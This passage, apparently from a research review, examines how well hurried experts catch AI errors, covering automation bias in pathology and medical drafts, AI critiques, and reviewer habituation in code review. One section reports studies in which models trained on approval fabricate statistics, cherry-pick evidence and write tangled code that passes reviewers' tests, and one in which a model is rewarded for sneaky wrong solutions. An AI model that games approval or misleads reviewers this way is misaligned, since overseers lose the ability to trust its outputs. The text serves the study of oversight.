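The 7% understates the chance that wrong advice will mislead an expert who would have been right alone. It is a share of all 560 judgements, and in many of those automation bias in the strict sense was impossible because the AI was right or the expert had already made a mistake.

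Some of the 38 may not have been cases of automation bias. A pathologist who estimates 26% one day could easily estimate 24% two weeks later without any advice. To measure this inconsistency, the researchers would have needed another group who judged the images alone both times.

The number of overturned assessments was 19 both with and without the countdown. But with so few cases, the experiment could have missed an increase of about four percentage points.

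The errors in the overturned cases were larger under time pressure, at 27.79 points compared with 19.42. But this comparison also uses only 19 cases on each side, and the errors varied so much that a gap of this size could easily be due to chance. The researchers report no significance test for it. This evidence alone doesn't show that time pressure makes these mistakes more severe.

### How much more the hurried experts relied on the AI

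The increase in reliance is better supported, because it draws on nearly all the judgements instead of only 38. Rosbach and colleagues found that average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Their measure is a variant of the weight of advice that always falls between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts. If a person's own estimate is 20 and the AI's is 40, the two measures compare as follows.

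| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

An expert who moves *away* from the AI, from 20 to 10, still gets a reliance score of 0.25. The experts made their two estimates at least two weeks apart, so some of the measured reliance is probably inconsistency.

Another analysis in the same paper avoids this problem. It treats the final estimate as a mixture of the expert's own estimate and the AI's, and calculates the weight of each. With the countdown, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 and the weight of the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. The researchers fitted the model separately to the hurried and unhurried judgements, which doesn't test whether the difference is significant. But the AI's weight rose by about as much as reliance did.

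The extra reliance wasn't always harmful, because the AI was often right. When the AI's estimate was further from the truth than their own, experts gave it less weight but didn't ignore it.

Experts who reported more experience relied less on the AI. The estimated difference between the most and least experienced groups was about 0.18 on the reliance scale, though the least experienced group had only two participants. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. Average confidence was almost the same with the countdown (3.63 on a five-point scale) as without it (3.65). A hurried reviewer may therefore feel sure of an answer partly because the AI gave the same one.

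Rosbach and colleagues also found confirmation bias, meaning that experts who had made a mistake accepted the AI's advice more readily when it was wrong in the same way. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.60 when it supported the expert's mistake and was within 15 points of their original estimate, compared with 0.43 when it was further away. Experts were also more confident when the AI supported their mistake.

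Time pressure appeared to weaken confirmation bias, though the researchers had expected the opposite. For each point of difference between the AI's estimate and the expert's original one, the final estimate was 0.65 points from the AI's without the countdown and 0.56 points with it. The researchers suggest that hurried experts may accept the AI's advice whether or not it agrees with what they already think.

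The change could simply be the same increase in reliance measured in another way. An expert who always moves 35% of the way towards the AI's answer leaves 65% of the original distance, and one who moves 44% of the way leaves 56%. The researchers recognised that fixed weights could produce this kind of result and ran a further analysis to rule this out for confirmation bias in general. They didn't repeat it for hurried judgements alone, so it is still unclear whether haste weakens confirmation bias.

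### When haste makes people rely less on AI

Earlier research gives conflicting results on how time pressure affects reliance on automation. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues in which people relied on automation more under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey in which they relied on it less. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the effect may depend on the task or setting.

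The effect of time pressure may also depend on whether people answer before they see the AI's answer. Swaroop and colleagues describe research by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change their minds. Having less time for the first answer had no consistent effect on how much people relied on the AI, but having less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

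Hurried reviewers may therefore tend to keep the answer they already have, whether it is the AI's answer, shown first, or one they have already committed to themselves. This is a hypothesis, and it may not explain the difference between Rice's results and those of Rieger and Manzey.

Swaroop and colleagues' own experiments partly support it. Members of the public solved logic puzzles online. In each puzzle, they chose a medicine for a sick alien, using a list of symptoms and rules on the screen. Some saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation from the start, while others saw them only after giving an answer. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

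In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Those who saw the AI's answer first followed its wrong or inferior advice 51% of the time without timers and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). People tended to keep working quickly after the timers disappeared, so the comparison may have understated the effect of time pressure.

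The researchers then ran a second experiment with 316 people, each of whom worked either with timers throughout or without them. This time, people who saw the AI's answer first followed its wrong or inferior advice 59% of the time with timers and 41% of the time without them (p = 0.008).

The same carry-over may have affected the pathologists, since each worked with and without the countdown in the same round. It could also happen in a workplace if experts who get used to rushing through a backlog keep rushing after it clears.

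### Physicians reviewing drafted messages

Physicians who use AI drafts to reply to patients often have both an answer on the screen and a full inbox. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) that Epocrates reported, most of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors in the drafts. The reported figures don't compare physicians who had more time with those who had less, so they can't show whether haste caused the failures. They also don't show how many of the missed errors were automation bias in the strict sense, which depends on what the same physicians would have written unaided.

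Mistakes in such drafts can be serious. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. Physicians judged that about 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

In everyday use, clinicians reject most AI drafts. The review by Hu and colleagues includes two large trials in working clinics, where clinicians used only 12% and 20% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always needed to edit drafts before sending them. These findings suggest that physicians don't simply accept what the AI writes. But a physician who rejects one draft because it is too long or misses the question can still overlook a wrong dose in the next.

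Time records don't show whether haste matters. In the trial with 20% use, clinicians spent as much time reading and writing as they had before the drafts arrived. To find out, researchers would have to give physicians drafts with the same seeded errors and randomly vary how long they had to review them. A third group who wrote their replies without drafts would show which errors came from the AI's influence.

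### Recording one's own judgement first

The simplest way to keep reviewers from seeing the AI's answer first is to hide it until they have recorded their own. Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment shows the possible benefits and the drawbacks of doing this. The table gives accuracy as an average score, with full marks for the best medicine and half marks for an acceptable but inferior one.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Bad advice followed | Accuracy |
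|---|---|---|---|
| No timers, AI's answer first | 76 | 41% | 77% |
| No timers, own answer first | 79 | 36% | 79% |
| Timers, AI's answer first | 41 | 59% | 74% |
| Timers, own answer first | 55 | 44% | 76% |

Without timers, the order made no significant difference. With timers, people who answered before seeing the AI's answer followed bad advice significantly less often but took 14 seconds longer per puzzle. Over 100 puzzles, 40 of which came with bad advice, they would copy about 18 of the AI's mistakes instead of 24. They would need about 23 more minutes, or roughly four minutes for each mistake they avoided copying.

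Their overall accuracy was only two points higher, though, and that difference wasn't significant. People who follow bad advice less often may also ignore some good advice, or replace the AI's wrong answer with another wrong answer. Hurried people without AI scored only 51%, so even imperfect advice was much better than none.

Answering before seeing the AI's answer helped some people more than others. Swaroop and colleagues divided participants into those who followed bad advice more often and those who followed it less. Among hurried people who saw a mixture of formats, answering first raised the more reliant group's accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The less reliant group gained nothing and took longer. The analysis was exploratory, but people's reliance on the AI in the first half of the session predicted their reliance in the second. An organiser could therefore use seeded errors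 to identify which reviewers need to answer first.

Experts may respond differently from people solving unfamiliar puzzles. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Fogliato and colleagues found that people took about as long in either order, and that experts may pay less attention to the AI's advice once they have reached their own answer. Paying less attention protects them from wrong advice, but also means they benefit less from good advice.

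Recording an answer first suits short judgements, such as a diagnosis or an estimate. A reviewer can't reasonably write their own 50-page report before reviewing the AI's, but they could read the request first and note what a good answer must contain. For example, a physician might read a patient's message and write "ask about chest pain, stop the ibuprofen" before opening the draft. A missing warning would then be easier to notice. This is an extrapolation from the puzzle experiment. Writing the notes would also take some of the time the draft was supposed to save.

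### Source passages instead of an explanation

Another option is to keep the AI's answer on screen but change what appears beside it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting material for people checking facts that an AI had extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. The 162 participants, 54 in each group, were members of the public. Each judged 15 answers to questions such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong.

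One group had the full article. Another had the three paragraphs that an ordinary search method ranked as the best match for the AI's answer. The last group had an explanation written by a language model, which participants understood to be a different AI checking the answer. No group had a time limit.

The table shows what the results imply for 100 answers, 30 of them wrong. The numbers of errors caught and false alarms are approximate because they are calculated from the reported accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted.

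| Supporting material | Seconds per answer | Wrong answers caught (of 30) | False alarms (of 70 right answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 22 | 6 |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 24 | 11 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 12 | 1 |

Irons and colleagues found that people with the AI explanation were fastest but significantly worse at spotting wrong answers, catching only about 40% of them. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups (80.8% to 85.7%), because the explanations also prevented most false alarms. The groups were also equally confident. An organisation that looked only at speed, overall accuracy and confidence would probably have chosen the explanations.

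Replacing the explanations with source passages would take about 13 more minutes per 100 answers. Reviewers would catch about 12 more errors but raise about ten more false alarms, which someone would have to sort out. If reviewers got the full article instead of passages, they would take another 21 minutes and catch no more errors, but would raise about five fewer false alarms.

The full article may still be the better choice for complicated answers. When an answer was a list or a summary, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation. They also did somewhat better than people with the passages, but that difference could have been due to chance. Three paragraphs are often enough to check a location, but they may leave out something that a summary should have included.

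The experiment tested AI explanations under unfavourable conditions. The researchers told the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. A model asked to give the case for and against might mislead people less, and professional reviewers who know the subject might be harder to persuade. Nobody was under time pressure, so the results don't show how the three kinds of material would compare when reviewers are rushed. Hurried reviewers might stop reading the passages or rely even more on the explanation.

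### Recommendations with and without reasons

Giving reasons for a recommendation can make people, including experts, follow it more often. In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues studied 72 experts and 156 other screeners as they decided which of 48 entries in a health innovation competition should advance to the next round. Some screeners worked without AI. Others saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, either alone or with a written rationale.

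Screeners who had AI recommendations were nine percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On subjective criteria, which called for personal judgement, screeners followed GPT-4's recommendation 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale. The rationale made no difference on objective criteria, which screeners could compare with the facts. The results were similar for experts and non-experts.

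The subjective criteria had no right answers, so it is impossible to count the errors the rationales caused or prevented, or to calculate the minutes spent per error. Following GPT-4 more often could have made the decisions better or worse. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model's rationale is plausible text rather than a record of how the model reached its recommendation. A persuasive rationale therefore isn't good evidence that the recommendation is right.

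Mouse records showed that screeners who clicked more on the AI's recommendations to fail entries on objective grounds were also more likely to overrule them, especially when the recommendations came with a rationale. Looking more closely may have helped the screeners find flaws in the recommendations, or they may have looked more closely because they already disagreed. If the first explanation is right, a rationale is most useful when it contains a claim that the reviewer has the ability and time to check. For matters of opinion, an organiser could show the recommendation and its reasons only after the expert has recorded a verdict.

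## AI outputs trained to win quick approval

Developers train many AI models on people's approval, which can make errors in the models' outputs harder to see. Most of the findings so far come from fields where the way people review the work doesn't affect what they have to find. In radiology, for example, reading scans in a hurry doesn't make later tumours harder to see.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs or choose between them, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher.

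Training tends to remove only the errors that raters notice, because only those lower the score. If the raters were in a hurry, the errors that remain are the ones a quick check misses. Human writers also learn what their reviewers look for, but few have thousands of drafts reviewed.

### The same reviewers, a lower detection rate

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, 30 of them wrong. Fifteen of the wrong outputs have easy errors, which a quick check finds 90% of the time, and 15 have hard errors, which it finds 10% of the time. On average the check finds 13.5 of the easy errors and 1.5 of the hard ones, so it catches half of the wrong outputs.

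The 15 wrong outputs that pass are a different mixture, with 1.5 easy errors and 13.5 hard ones. If reviewers who are just as skilled and careful give those 15 the same quick check, they find 1.35 errors of each kind, or 2.7 of the 15 (18%).

Training a model to win quick approval can have the same effect as that first check. Suppose the trained model is wrong as often as before, but its errors now have the same mix as those the first check missed. Suppose also, for simplicity, that reviewers never flag a correct output.

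| Per 100 outputs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 70 |
| Wrong, with an easy error | 15 | 3 |
| Wrong, with a hard error | 15 | 27 |
| Wrong outputs that a quick check finds | 15 | 5.4 |
| Outputs that reviewers approve | 85 | 94.6 |

Approval rises by nearly ten points while correctness stays at 70%. A manager who tracked only approval would conclude that the model had improved.

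Extra review time may also become more valuable after training. Before training, a longer check that finds 95% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones catches about eight more wrong outputs than the quick check, and this gain rises to about 14 afterwards. But this depends on reviewers being able to find the hard errors with more time.

These numbers are invented, and real training often makes a model more accurate as well. The example shows only that reviewers' detection rate on one model's outputs may not hold for the next model.

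Training a model to pass automatic tests can select for errors that the tests miss in the same way. METR found that maintainers wouldn't merge some code that passes tests. This fits the pattern, but it doesn't show that training was the cause.

### The 2024 experiment

Wen and colleagues looked for this effect in two language models that were small even by 2024 standards. Each had about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. People then judged outputs that each model had produced before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they came from.

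The 35 readers came from the freelancing site Upwork, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. The ten programmers were students of computer science or electronic engineering. Readers had three minutes per answer, while programmers had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The researchers had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, but dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round. They paid more for correct verdicts.

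The experiment used three sources of reward:

- for reading, a reward model that imitated the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments with no time limit;
- also for reading, a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models;
- for programming, a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

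Only the programming rule was designed to copy a quick check. In a pilot, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with the reviewers' at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different reviewers' verdicts.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval of all outputs (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
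| Wrong outputs approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Mistaken verdicts, after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. In the first column, the readers' detection rate fell from 59% to 35%, and they did worse overall than chance. On programming, approval of wrong outputs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The researchers calculated this rate only from questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise wasn't simply due to the trained model making its errors on harder questions.

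Reviewers didn't put in less effort either. The readers used their full three minutes with both versions. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models directly on whether their outputs were correct, and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. This time correctness improved, and approval of wrong outputs rose much less. This supports the idea that the flawed reward, rather than further training itself, caused the problem.

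### How the wrong outputs got through

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but readers found the trained version's inventions more convincing. In one case, it fabricated statistics, and the reader cited them as a reason to agree. It also picked genuine passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. The trained version argued consistently for one answer, while the untrained version sometimes switched to defending the other, which showed readers that something was wrong. The trained version's faulty causal reasoning was also harder to spot.

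Wrong programs from the trained model often passed every test a reviewer wrote, typically three to five. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, while the untrained model's program for the same problem, also wrong, passed 58.3%. However, wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the reviewer's first test, and one failed test is usually enough to expose an error.

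The trained model's code was also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (small named pieces of a program that a reader can check separately). Reviewers who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests. Many reviewers first looked for code that would crash on unusual inputs, and the trained model made fewer such mistakes.

Predictable checks therefore put a reviewer at a disadvantage. A programmer who always tries two or three small inputs could use some of the same ten minutes to try a very large one. This is an inference from the tactics, since the experiment didn't compare ways of testing.

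### How far the result can be trusted

The experiment had no group that judged the outputs without a time limit, so it can't show how much extra time would have helped. Few participants were experts in the sense used here. The students knew Python, but they weren't professional programmers, and nobody reviewed work from their own profession.

The training itself has drawn more serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and reported two major problems with the reading task in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (December 2025). During training, the model received only the opening of each passage. They had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from them. The reward model received none of the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't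 check it against the text.

A model in that position can learn to sound correct but not to be correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, their model answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B.

They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they removed the passages again but kept the newer model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original pattern may also depend on the particular model or prompts.

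According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the missing text as part of the design, saying that real reviewers also work with limited information. This defence has some merit, since a manager who approves a summary without opening the source has much the same limited information as that reward model. But the 2024 paper presented its training as standard practice and didn't mention that the passages were cut.

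The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading outputs, at least on the reading task. The human results still stand, because people did approve more of the wrong answers that these models wrote. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows how often hurried readers would approve wrong answers from their corrected model. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment. About a third of its problem descriptions were cut short too, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They think the general risk is plausible but the reported effects are probably much too large.

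*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers separate but less direct evidence. After RLHF, the share of responses that received a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (true statements chosen to mislead). Satisfied readers overlook faults like these, but the results don't measure how many errors an expert would miss in a given time.

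### Training outputs to be easy to check

Rewarding correctness alone doesn't guarantee outputs that people can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family to get the right answers to primary-school maths problems. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors who had at most 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

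The researchers then tried rewarding solutions that a weaker checker could follow. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model wrote solutions in two roles, and it was rewarded when the verifier accepted a correct solution in the helpful role or an incorrect one in the sneaky role. The researchers then trained the verifier on these solutions and repeated the cycle.

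By the end, contractors could judge the helpful solutions as well as they had judged the original model's, and the helpful solutions were correct far more often. They were still correct less often than those of the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. An organisation that reviews every output might accept this loss, because a slightly less accurate model could leave fewer errors after review if reviewers can spot its mistakes.

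The sneaky role resembles the earlier example of easy and hard errors. Its early wrong solutions often had several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound but had a single flaw, such as an equation that didn't match the wording of the problem, and contractors caught fewer of them. Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part was a pilot with possible design flaws. They also rewarded deception on purpose, so the result shows that selection can produce errors like these, but not whether ordinary training does.

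### AI-written critiques

A reviewer who is short of time could ask another AI system to point out possible errors. If hurried experts mostly overlook errors rather than misjudge them, as radiologists do, this could save them much of the search.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, and CriticGPT found substantially more of them than other contractors did when reviewing the code. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. The researchers thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because some lacked knowledge of particular software libraries.

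Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote much more complete reviews than those who worked alone. They also reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did by itself, because they often deleted its comments. They added comments less often than they deleted them, and their reviews were no more complete than CriticGPT's own. So in this experiment the contractors mainly filtered CriticGPT's comments, and they could easily miss a bug that it had missed.

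Critiques also exposed problems in answers that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critique raised a problem, a second contractor agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The gap probably overstates the benefit, because the 24% seems to leave out answers in which CriticGPT found nothing wrong.

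Newer systems find many planted errors, though they were tested on scientific papers written by people rather than on AI outputs. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best AI reviewer found 71, the worst found 30, and all the systems together found 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), the best single model found 71.6% of the inserted errors and all the models together found 83.3%. Combining critiques from different systems catches more errors but also produces more comments to read.

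The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all things he had deleted from the paper. People also find omissions hard to notice, so an expert with an AI critique might do well to spend some of the time it saves looking for what is missing from the output.

### Whether critiques help within the same minutes

A critique takes time to read and check, and some of its points will be wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct. At that rate, about two points in a ten-point critique would be wrong, and a reviewer with three minutes would have 18 seconds to judge each point. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so his figures don't show how much sorting the critiques would require.

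Long, poorly prioritised reviews make this worse. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), a report on AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. But they also complained that the reviews were too long, and that the AI misread some equations and tables and had difficulty separating serious problems from minor ones. A hurried expert would probably find an AI critic more useful if it gave its three most serious objections, each with the passage concerned, than if it listed everything.

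Reviewers may also rely on the critique as they would on other AI advice. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes four people who rated a research paper after being given the same AI critique. Their scores were 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have made their scores more similar, but four people and one paper are too few to tell.

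*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports how long people took to answer exam questions themselves, judge AI answers, and judge AI critiques. On one English exam, the average time fell from 22.4 minutes for answering to 15.5 minutes for judging critiques. On a maths exam with a different model, people were right 53.1% of the time when they judged the AI's answers and 56.3% when they judged its critiques. However, the time saved is relative to answering the questions from scratch, and the three-point gain in accuracy could be chance.

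None of these experiments compared reviewers with and without a critique under a fixed time limit, so it is still unknown whether critiques restore a hurried expert's detection rate. The AI explanations that Irons and colleagues tested lowered detection, but a model told to look for faults could well have a different effect from one told to justify the answer.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out a trial that would come closer to an answer. Reviewers first write a report on a paper alone. The researchers then randomly assign them to receive AI feedback or to spend the same amount of time on a second look without it. The main measure is how many major problems they find. The trial also counts mistaken major objections and how often reviewers withdraw or soften a correct objection without good reason. If the AI feedback also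 helped reviewers find other problems, a count of problems found would not reveal that they had dropped or weakened correct objections.

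## How long sessions and repeated approvals change review

Experiments on review usually last one session, but experts whose job is to check AI outputs may do it all day for months. If these reviewers begin to approve more, their manager may use the word "fatigue" for any of several different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

### Five things that people call fatigue

A reviewer who is tired from working many hours or sleeping badly is likely to make more mistakes of every kind, including rejecting good outputs.

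A vigilance decrement is a decline in how well people detect rare targets as a session goes on. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, note that the decline is usually complete after 25 to 35 minutes.

*Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2025) defines decision fatigue as a tendency to make less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. The easier decision isn't always approval; a nurse who is unsure about a caller, for example, may find it easier to send them to hospital than to keep asking questions.

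Habituation, a decline in scrutiny over weeks or months of repeated approvals, may happen faster with AI agents that ask permission for each action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users confirm so many requests that they stop paying close attention to them.

Justified trust can look like inattention. An expert who has checked 500 drafts thoroughly and found three errors has good reason to check the next one more briefly.

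| | When it develops | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Over a long day, or after poor sleep | More missed errors and more false alarms, until the reviewer rests |
| Vigilance decrement | Within one session | Reviewers find fewer errors late in the session, though later outputs contain just as many |
| Decision fatigue | As decisions accumulate since the last break | Reviewers choose their usual or easiest verdict more often, then recover after a break |
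| Habituation | Over weeks or months | Reviewers check less even though the AI makes as many errors as before |
| Justified trust | Over weeks or months | Reviewers check less after the AI improves, and more if it gets worse |

When a reviewer catches fewer bad outputs as a session goes on, false alarms (good outputs wrongly rejected) help to explain why. If false alarms fall too, the reviewer may only have become more reluctant to reject anything. If they stay the same or rise, the reviewer has become worse at telling good outputs from bad ones.

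Habituation and justified trust are the hardest to tell apart, because both lead reviewers to spend less time and approve more. An organisation can only separate them if it knows how often the outputs are wrong. A change of model can provide a test if the new model makes more errors and the reviewers don't know it. Reviewers whose trust depends on evidence should check more closely once they notice the errors, while habituated reviewers carry on as before. But reviewers whose trust was once justified may also carry on as before, because they now check too little to notice that the AI has become worse.

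### Seven months of approving AI-written code

Yu and colleagues looked for habituation by comparing the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews of pull requests from AI agents. The 400 reviewers each wrote at least ten reviews between January and July 2025, for a total of 11,429.

Reviewers approved 30.1% of the requests in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. From the earliest tenth of their reviews to the latest, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and the median wait for a review grew about 3.5-fold. Some 52% of reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and 20% didn't change.

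The pull requests didn't get smaller, so the change isn't obviously due to later ones being easier to review. Reviewers in these projects hadn't become more lenient in general either. In January they approved 30.7% of agents' requests and 37.8% of people's, but by June they approved agents' requests about ten percentage points more often than people's. This comparison covers the whole pool of reviewers and doesn't follow individuals over time.

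Yu and colleagues think habituation explains higher approval rates better than justified trust does, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more but still inspect the code as closely as before.

That argument doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. A reviewer with good reason to trust a system should inspect its work less closely, because they will find fewer errors per minute of checking. Comments are also a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code. Reviewers often comment when they find a fault, so they would comment less on better code however carefully they read it. An approval tends to need fewer comments than a request for changes, so anyone who approves more often will probably comment less.

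The rise in approvals is well supported, but its cause is uncertain. All four of the main agents received updates in 2025, which may have improved their code, and the researchers had no measure of code quality. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks the agents did well and how to describe them, which would improve the code without any change to the AI. The longer wait doesn't settle the cause, because it doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

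### What the reviewers wrote

In a September 2026 follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang examined the language of the comments and again found a rise in approvals, from 30.5% to 36.6% when each reviewer counted equally. But they used the same 11,429 reviews, so this isn't an independent replication.

They had expected reviewers who were losing interest to write vaguer and more repetitive comments. They tested 10,104 comments on four measures:

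- the variety of the vocabulary;
- how unpredictable the mixture of words was;
- technical detail, such as file names and line numbers;
- whether the comment asked a question or called for some action.

None of the four declined steadily with experience. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the earliest tenth and 17.5 in the latest. With the earlier paper, this suggests that reviewers left fewer comments but put about as much effort into each one. That would be expected if they were finding fewer problems, but it could also happen if they looked at less of the code.

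The follow-up did find that individual reviewers' later comments differed from their earlier ones by more than chance would explain, when a language model converted each comment into numbers representing its meaning. The researchers suggest monitoring this drift as a sign of habituation, but it isn't a reliable one. Their best classifier scored 0.74 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, when deciding whether a group of comments came from the later half of someone's reviews. Labelling every group "later" would have scored 0.71. A reviewer's comments could also change because the reviewer had moved to a different part of the project.

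Reviewers' approvals tended to change before the technical detail in their comments did, so an organisation that monitors the language of comments for signs of a change in review may notice it late.

### Twice as many reviews, the same number of comments

Experts may also examine each output less because they have more outputs to review. At the company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, managers asked developers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

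The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. But the typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, while approving about twice as many changes without comment.

A fixed capacity for careful review could explain nearly all of this. If 1.5 times as many reviewers each write as many commented reviews as before, but there are 3.1 times as many pull requests, the commented share falls from 39% to about 19%, even if no reviewer becomes habituated or tired. Breaks wouldn't help much in that case, because reviewers would return to the same queue.

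The company's quality measures did not get noticeably worse. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, as did the share that reverted an earlier change. In the two weeks after merging their AI-written changes, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. If lighter human review had let through a lot of bad code, some of these figures should have changed.

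But none of them measures the detection rate. Reviewers can keep the merge rate high by approving everything. Reversals reflect only errors that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change, so they leave out undiscovered security flaws. Automated review also expanded from about 19% of pull requests to 84%, and may have caught errors that people missed. The evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that there was no sudden drop in quality, but no stronger claim.

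Other evidence on how closely people read AI-written code is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from four of five agents drew more comments on average than those written by people. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that nobody except the contributor reviewed or commented on 79.0% of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that output rose in leading open-source AI projects while human comments per line of code fell.

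These results needn't contradict one another, because they use different denominators. A 300-line pull request with three comments has more comments than a 100-line pull request with two, but half as many per line.

### Mammograms read in batches

Software records can't show how many errors reviewers missed, but in cancer screening, biopsies later establish the correct verdict in many cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues ran a randomised trial at 46 English breast screening centres, where 360 qualified readers examined mammograms from 1,194,147 women.

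In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches. The median batch in the trial had 35 women. If both readers go through a batch in the same order and their attention declines, both will be least alert for the same women. The trial's software therefore gave the two readers opposite orders for a randomly chosen half of the batches. One reader would then be fresh for the cases the other reached last, so together they should find more cancers.

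Detection rates showed no clear difference between the two arrangements. Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they read the cases in opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The plausible range for the difference ran from 0.02 percentage points fewer cancers with opposite orders to 0.04 more.

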